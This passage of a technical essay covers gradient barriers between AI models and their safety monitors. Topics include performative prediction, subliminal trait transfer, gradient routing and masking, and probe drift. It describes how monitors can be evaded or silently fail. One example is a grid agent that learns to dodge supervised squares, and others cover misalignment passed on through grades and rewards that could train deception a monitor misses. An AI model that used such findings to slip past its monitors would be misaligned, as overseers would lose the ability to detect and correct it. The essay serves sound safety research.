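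### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of loops like this, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. In its opening example, a bank judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write φ for a predictor's parameters, D(φ) for the data that result from using that predictor, and ℓ for its loss. There are two natural meanings of "the best predictor":

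- φ* is *performatively stable* if no other predictor has a lower average loss on D(φ*), the data that φ* itself produces.
- φ* is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor has a lower average loss when each one faces the data that it would itself produce.

A stable predictor cannot be improved as long as the data stay fixed. To find an optimal one, developers must account for how the data would change in response to the predictor. Developers who repeatedly retrain on the latest data are searching for a stable predictor, since each round treats the current data as fixed.

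Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining gets there. Their condition uses three constants. The data are ε-sensitive if changing φ by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. And the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

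ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge. In the filter example, if the developers choose the threshold that minimises the squared distance from a + 0.8θ, then β equals γ, and ε is 0.4 because moving the threshold by 0.1 moves its target by 0.04. The distance to the stable point therefore shrinks by 60% each round, matching the sequence above.

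The theorem does not directly apply to neural networks, because their losses do not curve upwards in every direction. Without that curvature, retraining can fail to converge even if the data are only slightly sensitive to the predictor. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the predictor favours, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates forever between two wrong answers.

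The paper also simulates a contest similar to the one between a model and its monitor. A bank scores applicants, who then change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. These changes don't affect whether they repay. Repeatedly retraining the bank's scoring model settled in a few rounds when features were hard to change, but diverged when they were easy to change. If a model can easily alter what its monitor reads without altering its own behaviour, its developers could plausibly keep retraining the monitor without reaching a stable result.

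Stable and optimal points can differ. In an example adapted from the paper, a forecaster gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + φ, and the forecast influences the coin, so the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2φ. The stable forecast is 75%, which is also the true chance, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is 83%. The true chance is then only 77%, but the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

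### Accurate forecasts and bad outcomes

A stop-gradient on the coin's response would lead the forecaster to 75%. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this holds in general for an AI that only answers questions with probabilities. They later published the result as an appendix to a 2023 paper with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper.

Let p be the forecast and f(p) the probability of the event once the forecast is published. A fixed point is a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it, so f(p) = p. The forecaster is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which means that for any fixed probability, the expected score is highest when the forecast equals it. With a stop-gradient, training treats f(p) as a constant q. The best forecast for a constant q is q itself, so training can settle only where p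 = q = f(p). Without the stop-gradient, it can settle on a wrong forecast that scores well, such as the 83% one.

An accurate forecast can still come with a terrible outcome. Suppose an AI forecasts the chance p of a run on a bank, and depositors read the forecast. If p is below 50%, the true chance is 5% + 0.5p. If p is 50% or higher, frightened depositors withdraw their money and the true chance is 45% + 0.5p. The forecast equals the true chance at two points, 10% and 90%. An AI that starts at 40% and keeps correcting its forecast to the true chance moves to 25%, then 17.5%, and eventually 10%, while one that starts at 60% moves to 75%, then 82.5%, and eventually 90%. The average squared error is 0.09 at both points, so the score does not favour the one where a run is unlikely.

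The filter has the same weakness. The threshold matches the model and the model matches its data at both θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.3, so checking only whether the threshold and the model agree would not reveal that the pair at θ = 0.3 is riskier.

Treutlein and Hudson still prefer forecasters with a stop-gradient because people can base decisions on forecasts that reflect what the AI believes, and because the AI does not pick among the fixed points to suit itself. The fixed point it reaches depends on its starting point and the details of the procedure. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest forecasters predict only what they cannot influence. A monitor whose scores determine what its model learns next does not meet that condition.

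The result also depends on how the forecaster learns. A policy gradient credits each forecast with everything that followed it, including the world's response, so it moves the forecaster toward the optimal forecast instead of the fixed point. If developers used reinforcement learning to reward a monitor for accurate predictions about later models, the monitor could increase its reward by selecting data that make those models easier to predict, even with a stop-gradient in its own loss.

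### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In the examples so far, the data carried influence through something a person could in principle measure, such as risk or style. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a stranger case in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) closely follows the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats, although nothing in its training data mentioned an animal.

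Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Chauhan and Shah (2026) restate in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. In their restatement, if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the training data are about.

The core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let J be the table of slopes that says how the model's outputs on the training data respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size η, its weights change by η JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its product with Δ:

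Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) explains how this affects behaviour. The change Δ made the teacher more likely to choose its favourite, so the part of the student's step that lies along Δ tends to make the student more likely to choose it too. The rest of the step can add to this effect or cancel it, so the theorem guarantees that the student's weights move towards the teacher's, but not that any given trait will appear.

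A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Its answer in the number task is u + v, and its liking for cats is u. Both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to like cats raises its u to 1.2, which changes its number from 2 to 2.2. The student starts from the same weights and learns to output 2.2. Gradient descent splits the correction equally, so both of its weights rise to 1.1, and the student gains half of the teacher's increase in liking for cats. A student that started at u = 0.3 and v = 2.1 would output 2.4. Learning to output 2.2 would lower both of its weights by 0.1, reducing its liking for cats.

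Chauhan and Shah repeated an experiment of this kind with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's spare outputs on that noise. It then recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

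The effect disappeared when training moved the teacher too far from the shared starting weights. With a high learning rate, the teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but the student fell to 10.4%. Freezing the student's first layer also removed most of the effect. In these networks, the spare outputs carried nearly as much information about the digits as before, but the student could no longer use it. If language models behaved the same way, a monitor with heavy training of its own would pass on less than a lightly adapted one. That prediction is not yet reliable, because the networks were tiny.

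### How much the starting model matters

Developers often build a monitor by fine-tuning the model it will watch, since that model can already process the same text. If they then use the monitor to write or rewrite training examples for the model, the monitor and model become teacher and student with a shared starting point.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much that starting point matters. They used Pythia-160M, a small model with several versions that differ in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They had teacher models that favoured a particular animal generate number sequences, then trained student models on those sequences. They counted the students whose preference for that animal was stronger than any control student's.

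| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but having one makes a very large difference. The preference even passed between models of different designs, with a median rise of 2.5 points in the 14% of students that beat every control. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so developers may see effects of a different size in practice.

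In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues had the students write the text themselves and learn to match the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. Students built from the same model as their teacher no longer had a consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Building a monitor from another company's model may therefore help if the monitor only supplies text, but would help less if the monitored model trains on the monitor's probabilities.

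To look for the signal in the numbers, they also drew every number at random, matching only how often the biased teacher started a reply with each one. These random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia family of models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A filter that looks for suspicious patterns might therefore catch something in Pythia and much less in OLMo.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the low-rank adapter used in fine-tuning, and that it was absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. With an empty prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not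 far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

Their title overstates the case by calling subliminal learning an artifact of such adapters, since Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights. The two teams used different models and training settings, and the effect probably depends on details of the setup in ways that nobody can yet predict. Developers therefore have reason to test their own trained model rather than rely on a negative result from someone else's setup.

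Hatami and colleagues had models count shapes in pictures and then write numbers from a range set by the count. The researchers kept only pictures for which both the biased teacher and an unbiased one had counted correctly. Students of the biased teacher still picked its preferred animal more often, by up to about 10 percentage points, and the gap could grow with the number of examples. Their explanations also shared more words and phrases with the teacher's, even when all the models had chosen the same picture.

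### A teacher that only grades

Most monitors score what the model wrote rather than writing training data themselves. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this arrangement in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained teacher models to give harmful advice or other bad answers in one narrow area. The student models started from the same well-behaved model as the teachers and trained on harmless prompts in one of two main ways. Some imitated the teacher's answers after a filter had removed the bad ones. Others wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token.

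In the grading version, the student raises or lowers the probability of its own tokens according to the teacher's figures:

loss = average of Σ [log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)]

The teacher's weights stay fixed, and its figures enter the calculation as plain numbers. The set-up has a gradient firewall built in.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the starting model gave misaligned answers in 6.7% of cases and the teachers in 83.3%. Students that imitated a teacher's filtered answers reached 57.6%. Students whose teacher only graded them reached 67.2%, although they never trained on the teacher's text. In another test, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the students' own writing before each update. The filter discarded 15% to 20% of the answers, but the students ended up about as misaligned as without it, so grades on harmless answers were enough to pass on the misalignment.

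The training prompts also affected the amount of misalignment. When the students solved mathematics problems instead of answering general questions, the grading version led to 24.5% misaligned answers. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kind of misbehaviour the students pick up, and the data determine how much. Grades from a well-behaved teacher also brought misaligned students close to their original behaviour.

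An ordinary monitor is a weaker teacher than the ones in this experiment. Developers do not usually train monitors to misbehave, and a monitor normally gives one score for a whole answer, while these teachers gave a figure for every token, which reveals far more about their weights. The experiment does not show that an ordinary monitor would pass on a hidden trait, but it does make "the monitor only grades" a poor reason to assume it cannot, especially if the monitor and the model it grades share a base model and the grades are detailed.

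### One source for both

A model and a monitor can fail together even if neither has influenced the other. Suppose a company has people label factual claims as true or false, and trains both systems on those labels. The model states a falsehood in 10% of its answers, and the monitor misses 10% of all falsehoods. If these errors are unrelated, a falsehood gets past the monitor in 1% of answers. But if both systems learned from the same wrong labels, the monitor may miss the falsehoods the model states, and that share could be as high as 10%.

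Noninterference holds here because the damage comes from a common cause, not from one system acting on the other. Goodfire took a similar risk by using Gemini for both labels and evaluation.

Subliminal learning is a less visible form of the same problem. If developers train both systems on text generated by the same third model, both could inherit a trait that cannot be seen in the text. A reviewer who read every document would not find the source, and the monitor might treat the trait as normal.

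### The goblins

The best-documented case from a commercial system involves a harmless habit in ChatGPT, which used to offer a "Nerdy" personality with instructions to be playful with language. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the model began to mention mythical creatures more often. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

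OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained these words with outputs that did not. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that one reward signal scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. Training applied this reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but the model began mentioning goblins in other conversations too.

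OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gives two reasons why a rewarded habit may spread beyond the condition in which it earned the reward. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model will keep the habit to that condition. Developers also reuse the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples or preference data. Because some rewarded answers contain the habit, it appears more often in new outputs, and training on those outputs teaches the next model to use it even more.

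A slight preference is enough to start such a loop. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain some quirk. A filter keeps 60% of those answers and 50% of the rest, and the developers train the next model on what remains. Each round multiplies the odds of the quirk by 1.2. After ten rounds, about 11% of answers contain it, although the increase in any one round would not have looked alarming.

In its account, OpenAI does not say how much of the spread came from reused data and how much from the weights that all the personalities share. The scorer was also a style reward, not a safety monitor. Still, the developers had limited the reward to one condition, and its effect spread beyond it. If the scorer had favoured subtle flattery instead of an odd word, users and staff would probably have taken much longer to notice.

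In March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Switching off a faulty scorer does not clean the data it has affected, so developers also need a record of which outputs it scored and where they reused them.

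## Confining gradients to chosen parts of a network

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins in only one of ChatGPT's personalities, but all the personalities share the same weights, so nothing in the network confined the habit. An ordinary stop-gradient could not have confined it, because it blocks the same gradients for every training example. More selective firewalls control which weights each example can change. Developers can use them to direct what a model learns from risky examples into a part of the network that they can watch or delete.

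### A mask for each example

Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 in *Gradient routing*. Developers first sort the training examples into groups, such as stories about forests and all other stories, and choose a region of the network for one of the groups. They then give each group a mask, which is a set of numbers for connections in the computation graph. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient at a node is a sum over all the nodes it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term of this sum by the mask:

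g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient at node v, u runs over the nodes that v feeds into, and α(v, u) is the mask's value for the connection between them. A value of 1 gives ordinary backpropagation and 0 gives a stop-gradient. A fraction weakens the gradient, and a negative value reverses it. In PyTorch, one line applies the mask to a layer's activations:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
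```

The two parts add up to the original activations for any mask, so the model still uses its whole network to process every example. But only the part before the plus sign carries a gradient. After training, developers can ablate the chosen region, which means removing its neurons or setting its weights to zero. If everything the model learned from the risky examples is in that region, ablation removes the ability.

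### Absorption

Developers who can label every risky example could leave those examples out of training, so the case for gradient routing depends on how it handles the examples they fail to label. *Gradient routing* reports an effect it calls absorption, in which unlabelled examples of the same kind also train mainly the chosen region. The proposed explanation is that labelled examples build a skill in that region, which the model also uses on unlabelled examples. Because the model can then already predict the unlabelled examples fairly well, little error remains to train the rest of the network.

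Suppose a model's skill at a risky topic is r + f, where f is a weight in the chosen region and r is a weight outside it. Both start at 0, full skill is 1, and the loss is (1 − r − f)²/2. An unlabelled example raises both weights by the same small amount, while a labelled one raises only f. If developers label half the examples, r grows half as fast as f, and learning stops at r = 1/3 and f = 2/3. Deleting f leaves a third of the skill. If the developers instead filter out the labelled examples, the model reaches full skill from the unlabelled half, and there is no region to delete.

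This works only if the region stays active on unlabelled examples. If f were switched off for them, r would have to make up the whole shortfall and would reach 1. The researchers compared gradient routing with a method that does switch modules off, giving each group of examples its own expert module and running only one expert at a time. Deleting the risky expert removed the skill only when they had labelled every risky example.

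Absorption also means that gradient routing does not provide noninterference. In the example with r and f, the labelled examples never update r. But if the developers delete those examples, both weights learn equally from the rest, and r ends at 1/2 instead of 1/3. The labelled examples influence r by changing f, which changes the error on every other example. That influence is useful here, but a region trained by a monitor would affect the rest of its network in the same way, even if developers did not want it to.

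### Early experiments

The simplest experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (here 32) and reconstructs the picture from the list. The pictures were handwritten digits, and the researchers routed 0 to 4 to the top half of the list and 5 to 9 to the bottom half. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on the bottom half, without letting its training affect the encoding. The decoder's average error per pixel was 0.08 for the digits 5 to 9. For 0 to 4 the error was 0.32, and the decoder produced almost the same image every time.

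Training also included a penalty on large values in the encoding, so the masks did not achieve this alone. Without penalties, even an ordinary autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 produced an encoding from which a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 equally well, presumably because the strokes in a 7, for example, are useful for drawing a 1. A blocked gradient stops an example from changing certain weights, but those weights can still learn much the same thing from other examples.

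The researchers then turned to a language model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in its activations. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed any of these. This is evidence that absorption can extend beyond the examples developers label to others with related meanings.

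To test removal, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and treated any story with a word such as "tree" or "forest" as risky, which covered a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers, routed the tokens typical of forest stories to them, and deleted the added neurons after training. For the most typical tokens, they also set the mask on the original neurons in those layers to −0.75, so those neurons learned to predict the tokens worse.

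When the researchers had labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the skill than filtering did. With complete labels, filtering removed the skill most durably. Routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, especially when more data was routed. In one sample, the model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", probably leaving out the word "tree".

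The damage was larger in a model with 700 million weights, where the researchers routed 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on risky biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially did at least as much harm outside virology. After brief further training on general text and then on two of the risky texts, the remaining increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on general text. The region held more of the biology than of everything else, but the difference was visible only after this further training.

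The experiment closest to a model with a monitor uses reinforcement learning. An agent moves around a 25-square grid, and two of the squares end the episode. One holds a diamond, which the developers want the agent to reach, and the other holds a ghost. A supervisor can identify the final square in only some episodes, and the agent can see which squares are supervised. When the researchers simply penalised the agent for reaching ghosts that the supervisor saw, it learned to avoid supervised ghosts and seek out nearby unsupervised ones.

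In the routed version, the network had one expert module for each kind of square and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the supervisor could identify the final square, the update trained only the matching expert and the gate, which learned to favour that expert. Other episodes trained the whole network. After training, the researchers used the diamond expert to steer the agent. With 5% supervision, it did about as well as the alternatives with 30%.

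Here the supervisor's label determined which expert learned but did not change the reward. Unlike a model trained with a penalty, the agent therefore gained no reward by escaping the supervisor's notice. This is a promising alternative to penalties and screening, but the evidence comes from a toy environment. The method also requires the remaining module to behave sensibly without the other, which the researchers do not expect to be true in general.

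### Masking weights instead of activations

The original method masks gradients at activations, which fails to stop some unwanted updates and also blocks some intended ones. Suppose one layer computes h = w₁x and the next computes y = w₂h, with x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so y = 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss is 3 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. Multiplying the gradient at h by a mask of 0 removes the slope for w₁ but not for w₂, so a risky example can still change a weight that developers meant to protect. The mask also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers, where the risky region may have weights that the example is supposed to train.

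*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) fixed both problems by masking the weights' gradients. Its method, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient as usual, then sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update. In the example, neither w₁ nor w₂ changes, but earlier layers still receive their normal gradients.

The method divides the data into three groups. Examples labelled risky update only the chosen region. For examples labelled safe, the training code switches that region off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other examples, including risky ones that the labelling missed, train the whole network as usual. After training, developers set the region's weights to zero.

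### Measuring leakage into the protected weights

Shilov and colleagues tested how much the protected weights learn from the missed examples. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled, then tried to remove the Spanish from the models. In each layer of the largest model, the region for Spanish was one of 32 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 neurons.

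They measured leakage by comparison with ordinary training. After deleting the region, they recorded the model's loss on Spanish. They then worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have needed, on top of the English, to reach the same loss:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run

In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. The model that remained was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

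Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models with 8 to 64 million weights and found that it fell consistently as the models got larger. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. This trend is encouraging because labelling errors are hard to avoid in large datasets. But the largest model is very small by current standards, and the researchers increased the training data along with the model's size, so extending the trend to a commercial model would be a guess.

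The example with r and f cannot fully explain such low leakage. Protected weights far outnumber those in the region, so if each weight responded equally to an unlabelled example, most of what the model learned about Spanish would end up outside the region. Leakage also seems to be low because a region that already specialises in a subject attracts further learning about it. In gradient measurements on a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the Spanish region than English text did, even with all masks off.

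In the same measurements, Spanish text without masks also updated the protected weights, only slightly less strongly than English text did. A leakage of 0.007 therefore means that the protected weights learned very little usable Spanish, not that unlabelled Spanish barely changed them. For a monitor, low leakage of this kind could show that the protected weights had not acquired a particular skill, but they could still have changed in ways that the chosen test does not detect.

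Shilov and colleagues also varied how much Spanish the labels missed and how much English they wrongly marked as Spanish. When the labels missed at least some Spanish, masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most error rates. Its advantage was greatest when the labels caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. When the labels caught all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well and usually left the model better at English.

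### What the masking costs

In a larger test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each loss into a *compute penalty* to make it easier to interpret. A penalty of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

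| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The paper gives masking's penalty on general topics as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filters have negative penalties on these topics because the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed, so more of the filtered models' training was on general topics. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Whether that justifies the penalty depends on how dangerous the remaining biology would be, which loss on Wikipedia articles does not measure.

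A strict barrier also weakened the skill that the region was meant to hold. Before deletion, the masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology, so it had never become good at the subject. This is a problem if developers want to give a full version to trusted users and a reduced one to everyone else. When the researchers enlarged the biology region and let biology articles also update the embeddings and part of each layer, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. Deletion then raised it to only 88%, so the full version was more useful but the removal was less thorough.

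### Expert modules that also raise an alarm

A region that holds risky knowledge could also serve as a monitor, since its activity shows when the model is using that knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes adding small expert modules to a language model, each with a learned gate that switches it on. A virology module, for example, would receive gradients only from virology examples, and an extra loss would train its gate to open on them. If the gate opened while the model was answering a user, a separate program would check whether that user had permission to receive advanced virology. The program would stop the answer if, for example, a user without permission asked which of a virus's proteins are recognised by human antibodies.

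The model would need to open the gate to answer well, so ordinary training would favour accurate detection, whereas a penalty on a monitor's score can favour evasion. The monitor would also be part of the model, so it could not fall behind the model in ability as a small separate classifier might.

Wybitul proposes this design but reports no experiments with it. The work on gradient routing tested some of its components, including regions that hold a topic and, in the grid experiment, a learned gate. It did not test whether a gate in a language model can reliably detect risky requests. The paper lists false alarms, missed detections and performance in larger models as open problems. Developers would also have to choose the risk categories before the initial training, since nobody has yet adapted the method to fine-tuning.

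The alarm would depend on low leakage. If enough virology reached the ordinary weights, the model could answer without opening the gate, and the program would not detect it. Developers would also have to avoid penalising the model in later training whenever the program stopped an answer. Otherwise the policy gradient would favour answers that left the gate closed, reversing the incentive that made the design attractive. Absorption could cause false alarms. If routing "California" also captures Texas, a gate for dangerous virology may open for a school question about colds.

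### Insulating a robot's backbone

Robotics developers already use a gradient barrier inside large models, though not to isolate a safety monitor. Many robot controllers start from a vision-language model (the backbone) trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that takes the backbone's activations as input and produces smooth movements. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients can damage what the backbone has already learned.

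*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts a stop-gradient at every point where the expert reads from the backbone. *FineART* (2026) uses the same technique for two-armed robots.

The barrier protected the backbone's general knowledge, including its ability to follow instructions. The backbone still had to learn about robots, so in the same training run it learned to predict the robot's movements as a series of discrete tokens. It could also continue to train on captions and questions about images. Driess and colleagues consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also gets this training on movements. When they froze the backbone completely, the robot's performance fell to 0%.

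The stop-gradient helped more on some tasks than on others. When a robot had to put requested items in a drawer in an unfamiliar place, the version without a stop-gradient had trouble following the instructions. When robots cleared a table, that version could also follow instructions well if its training included general image and text data. Training on both kinds of movement data took about 20% more computation, but an earlier design that relied on the expert's gradient needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance.

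Others have since adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026), which applies it to laboratory robots, reports that training the backbone on the expert's loss made its representations less reliable. But Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* that earlier work had not separated the effect of the barrier from that of the movement tokens. They varied the two independently in simulated driving and in two designs for robot arms, and scored how much of each route or task the system completed.

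| Training | Driving | Robot arm, π0.5 design | Robot arm, MolmoAct2 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, barrier | 0.600 | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Tokens, no barrier | 0.703 | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| No tokens, barrier | 0.425 | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| No tokens, no barrier | 0.601 | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Removing the barrier helped in every comparison, and usually helped more when the backbone had no movement tokens to learn from. These results seriously challenge using the barrier by default, but they are not conclusive. Hancock and colleagues ran each condition once, and only in simulation. When they trained the driving model's backbone before adding the expert, the barrier made almost no difference as long as the backbone had movement tokens (0.648 with the barrier and 0.646 without). They also did not test whether the backbone kept its broader knowledge, which the barrier was mainly meant to protect. The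 driving model's written explanations were not consistently better with the barrier.

The movement tokens describe the same future path that the action expert learns to produce, so the backbone still learned from the expert's target even though the barrier blocked the expert's gradient. The same thing would happen if developers detached a hallucination probe and then fine-tuned the model on the probe's training labels. The probe's loss would send no gradient to the model, but the model would still adapt to the same labels, including the wrong ones.

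### Rewards that train only desires

Cloud, replying to Byrnes, suggested using gradient routing so that a monitor's rewards train only the weights that hold desires. It is unclear whether such weights exist, so he asked whether developers would have to build this separation in during the initial training, or whether interpretability methods could find the right weights afterwards. The routing experiments used topics and goals that people could label, such as Spanish, biology or a ghost on a grid. It is much harder to label a piece of text as training a desire rather than a belief, because most text involves both. The experts in the grid experiment come closest to separate desires, since each one steered the agent towards one kind of square. But each expert also received the whole state of the grid, so it could have formed its own beliefs about where everything was.

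Cloud also asked whether the pressure against the monitor would return indirectly. The example with r and f shows one way it could, since training one weight changed what the other learned. In a language model, a reward might train the desire weights to produce a form of deception that the monitor misses. If developers later used the model's outputs as ordinary training text, the belief weights would learn to predict that deception too, so the reward would shape what they learned without ever updating them.

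## Later fine-tuning and selection among runs

A stop-gradient or a mask works only while the code containing it is running, and most models go through several stages of training. A barrier that worked in one stage can fail in the next in three ways. Developers may leave it out to train the whole system end to end. They may keep it, but ordinary training may change the activations until the monitor's scores become inaccurate. Or they may repeatedly refit the monitor to the changed network and train the network against each new version. Even after training ends, a monitor can influence which model people use if developers choose among finished models by their monitor scores.

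### When later training removes the barrier

A stop-gradient is not stored in a model's saved weights. In the toy case with two weights, the barrier kept the slope for θ at 0. If a later stage starts from the same two weights without the barrier, the slope is 1 at the first step, however long it was 0 before. Developers may have a good reason to remove the barrier, since the simulated robots that Hancock and colleagues tested performed better without it. Anyone who fine-tunes a model with published weights also writes their own training code and can leave the barrier out.

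Gradient masking has a more durable effect, because developers delete the chosen region after training. Shilov and colleagues tested whether the deletion lasts when later training updates every weight. They fine-tuned the Wikipedia models from which they had removed biology on an even mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. For comparison, they included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method for making a finished model forget a subject.

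| Method of removal | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up. This is close to learning the subject from scratch, which is good evidence that masking had removed most of the knowledge, whereas RMU had mostly suppressed it. But the masked model was also slightly worse at everything else, which could slow any kind of learning. The researchers therefore compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages, the masked model recovered biology at the same pace as the weakly filtered one. Masking seems to resist fine-tuning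 about as well as filtering does, but probably not much better.

Fine-tuning that updates every weight can store virology outside the gated module, which is a problem for an alarm like the one Wybitul proposed. A user could also paste the missing facts into the prompt without any fine-tuning, and Shilov and colleagues expect masking to be vulnerable to this.

### When the encoding turns or shifts

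If developers keep the barrier, the monitor's loss still cannot change the model, but the rest of training can. Continued training can cause *representation drift*, a change in how the model encodes a concept. A probe measures activations along one fixed direction, so drift can make it fail even if the model still encodes the concept as clearly as before.

Suppose a probe's scores for good and bad cases each have a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 3 apart. The difference between a random bad score and a random good one then averages 3. Its standard deviation is √2, because the two variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive. If the encoding turns by an angle a, only part of the separation still lies along the old probe's direction:

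AUC = Φ(3 × cos a / √2)

Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard normal distribution is below z. The table assumes that the spread is the same in every direction and that the alarm threshold lies halfway between the original averages.

| Change in the encoding | AUC of the old probe | Bad cases caught at the old threshold | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 93% | 0.983 |
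| Turn of 30 degrees | 0.967 | 90% | 0.983 |
| Turn of 60 degrees | 0.856 | 77% | 0.983 |
| Turn of 90 degrees | 0.500 | 50% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 3 | 0.983 | 7% | 0.983 |

A fresh probe works as well as before because the two classes are still 3 standard deviations apart in some direction. The old probe works almost as well if that direction has turned moderately, but does no better than chance if it has turned by a right angle. In the last row, every score falls by the same amount. Bad cases still rank above good ones and the AUC stays the same, so a developer who checks only the AUC would miss that the alarm has almost stopped working.

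### Measurements before and after fine-tuning

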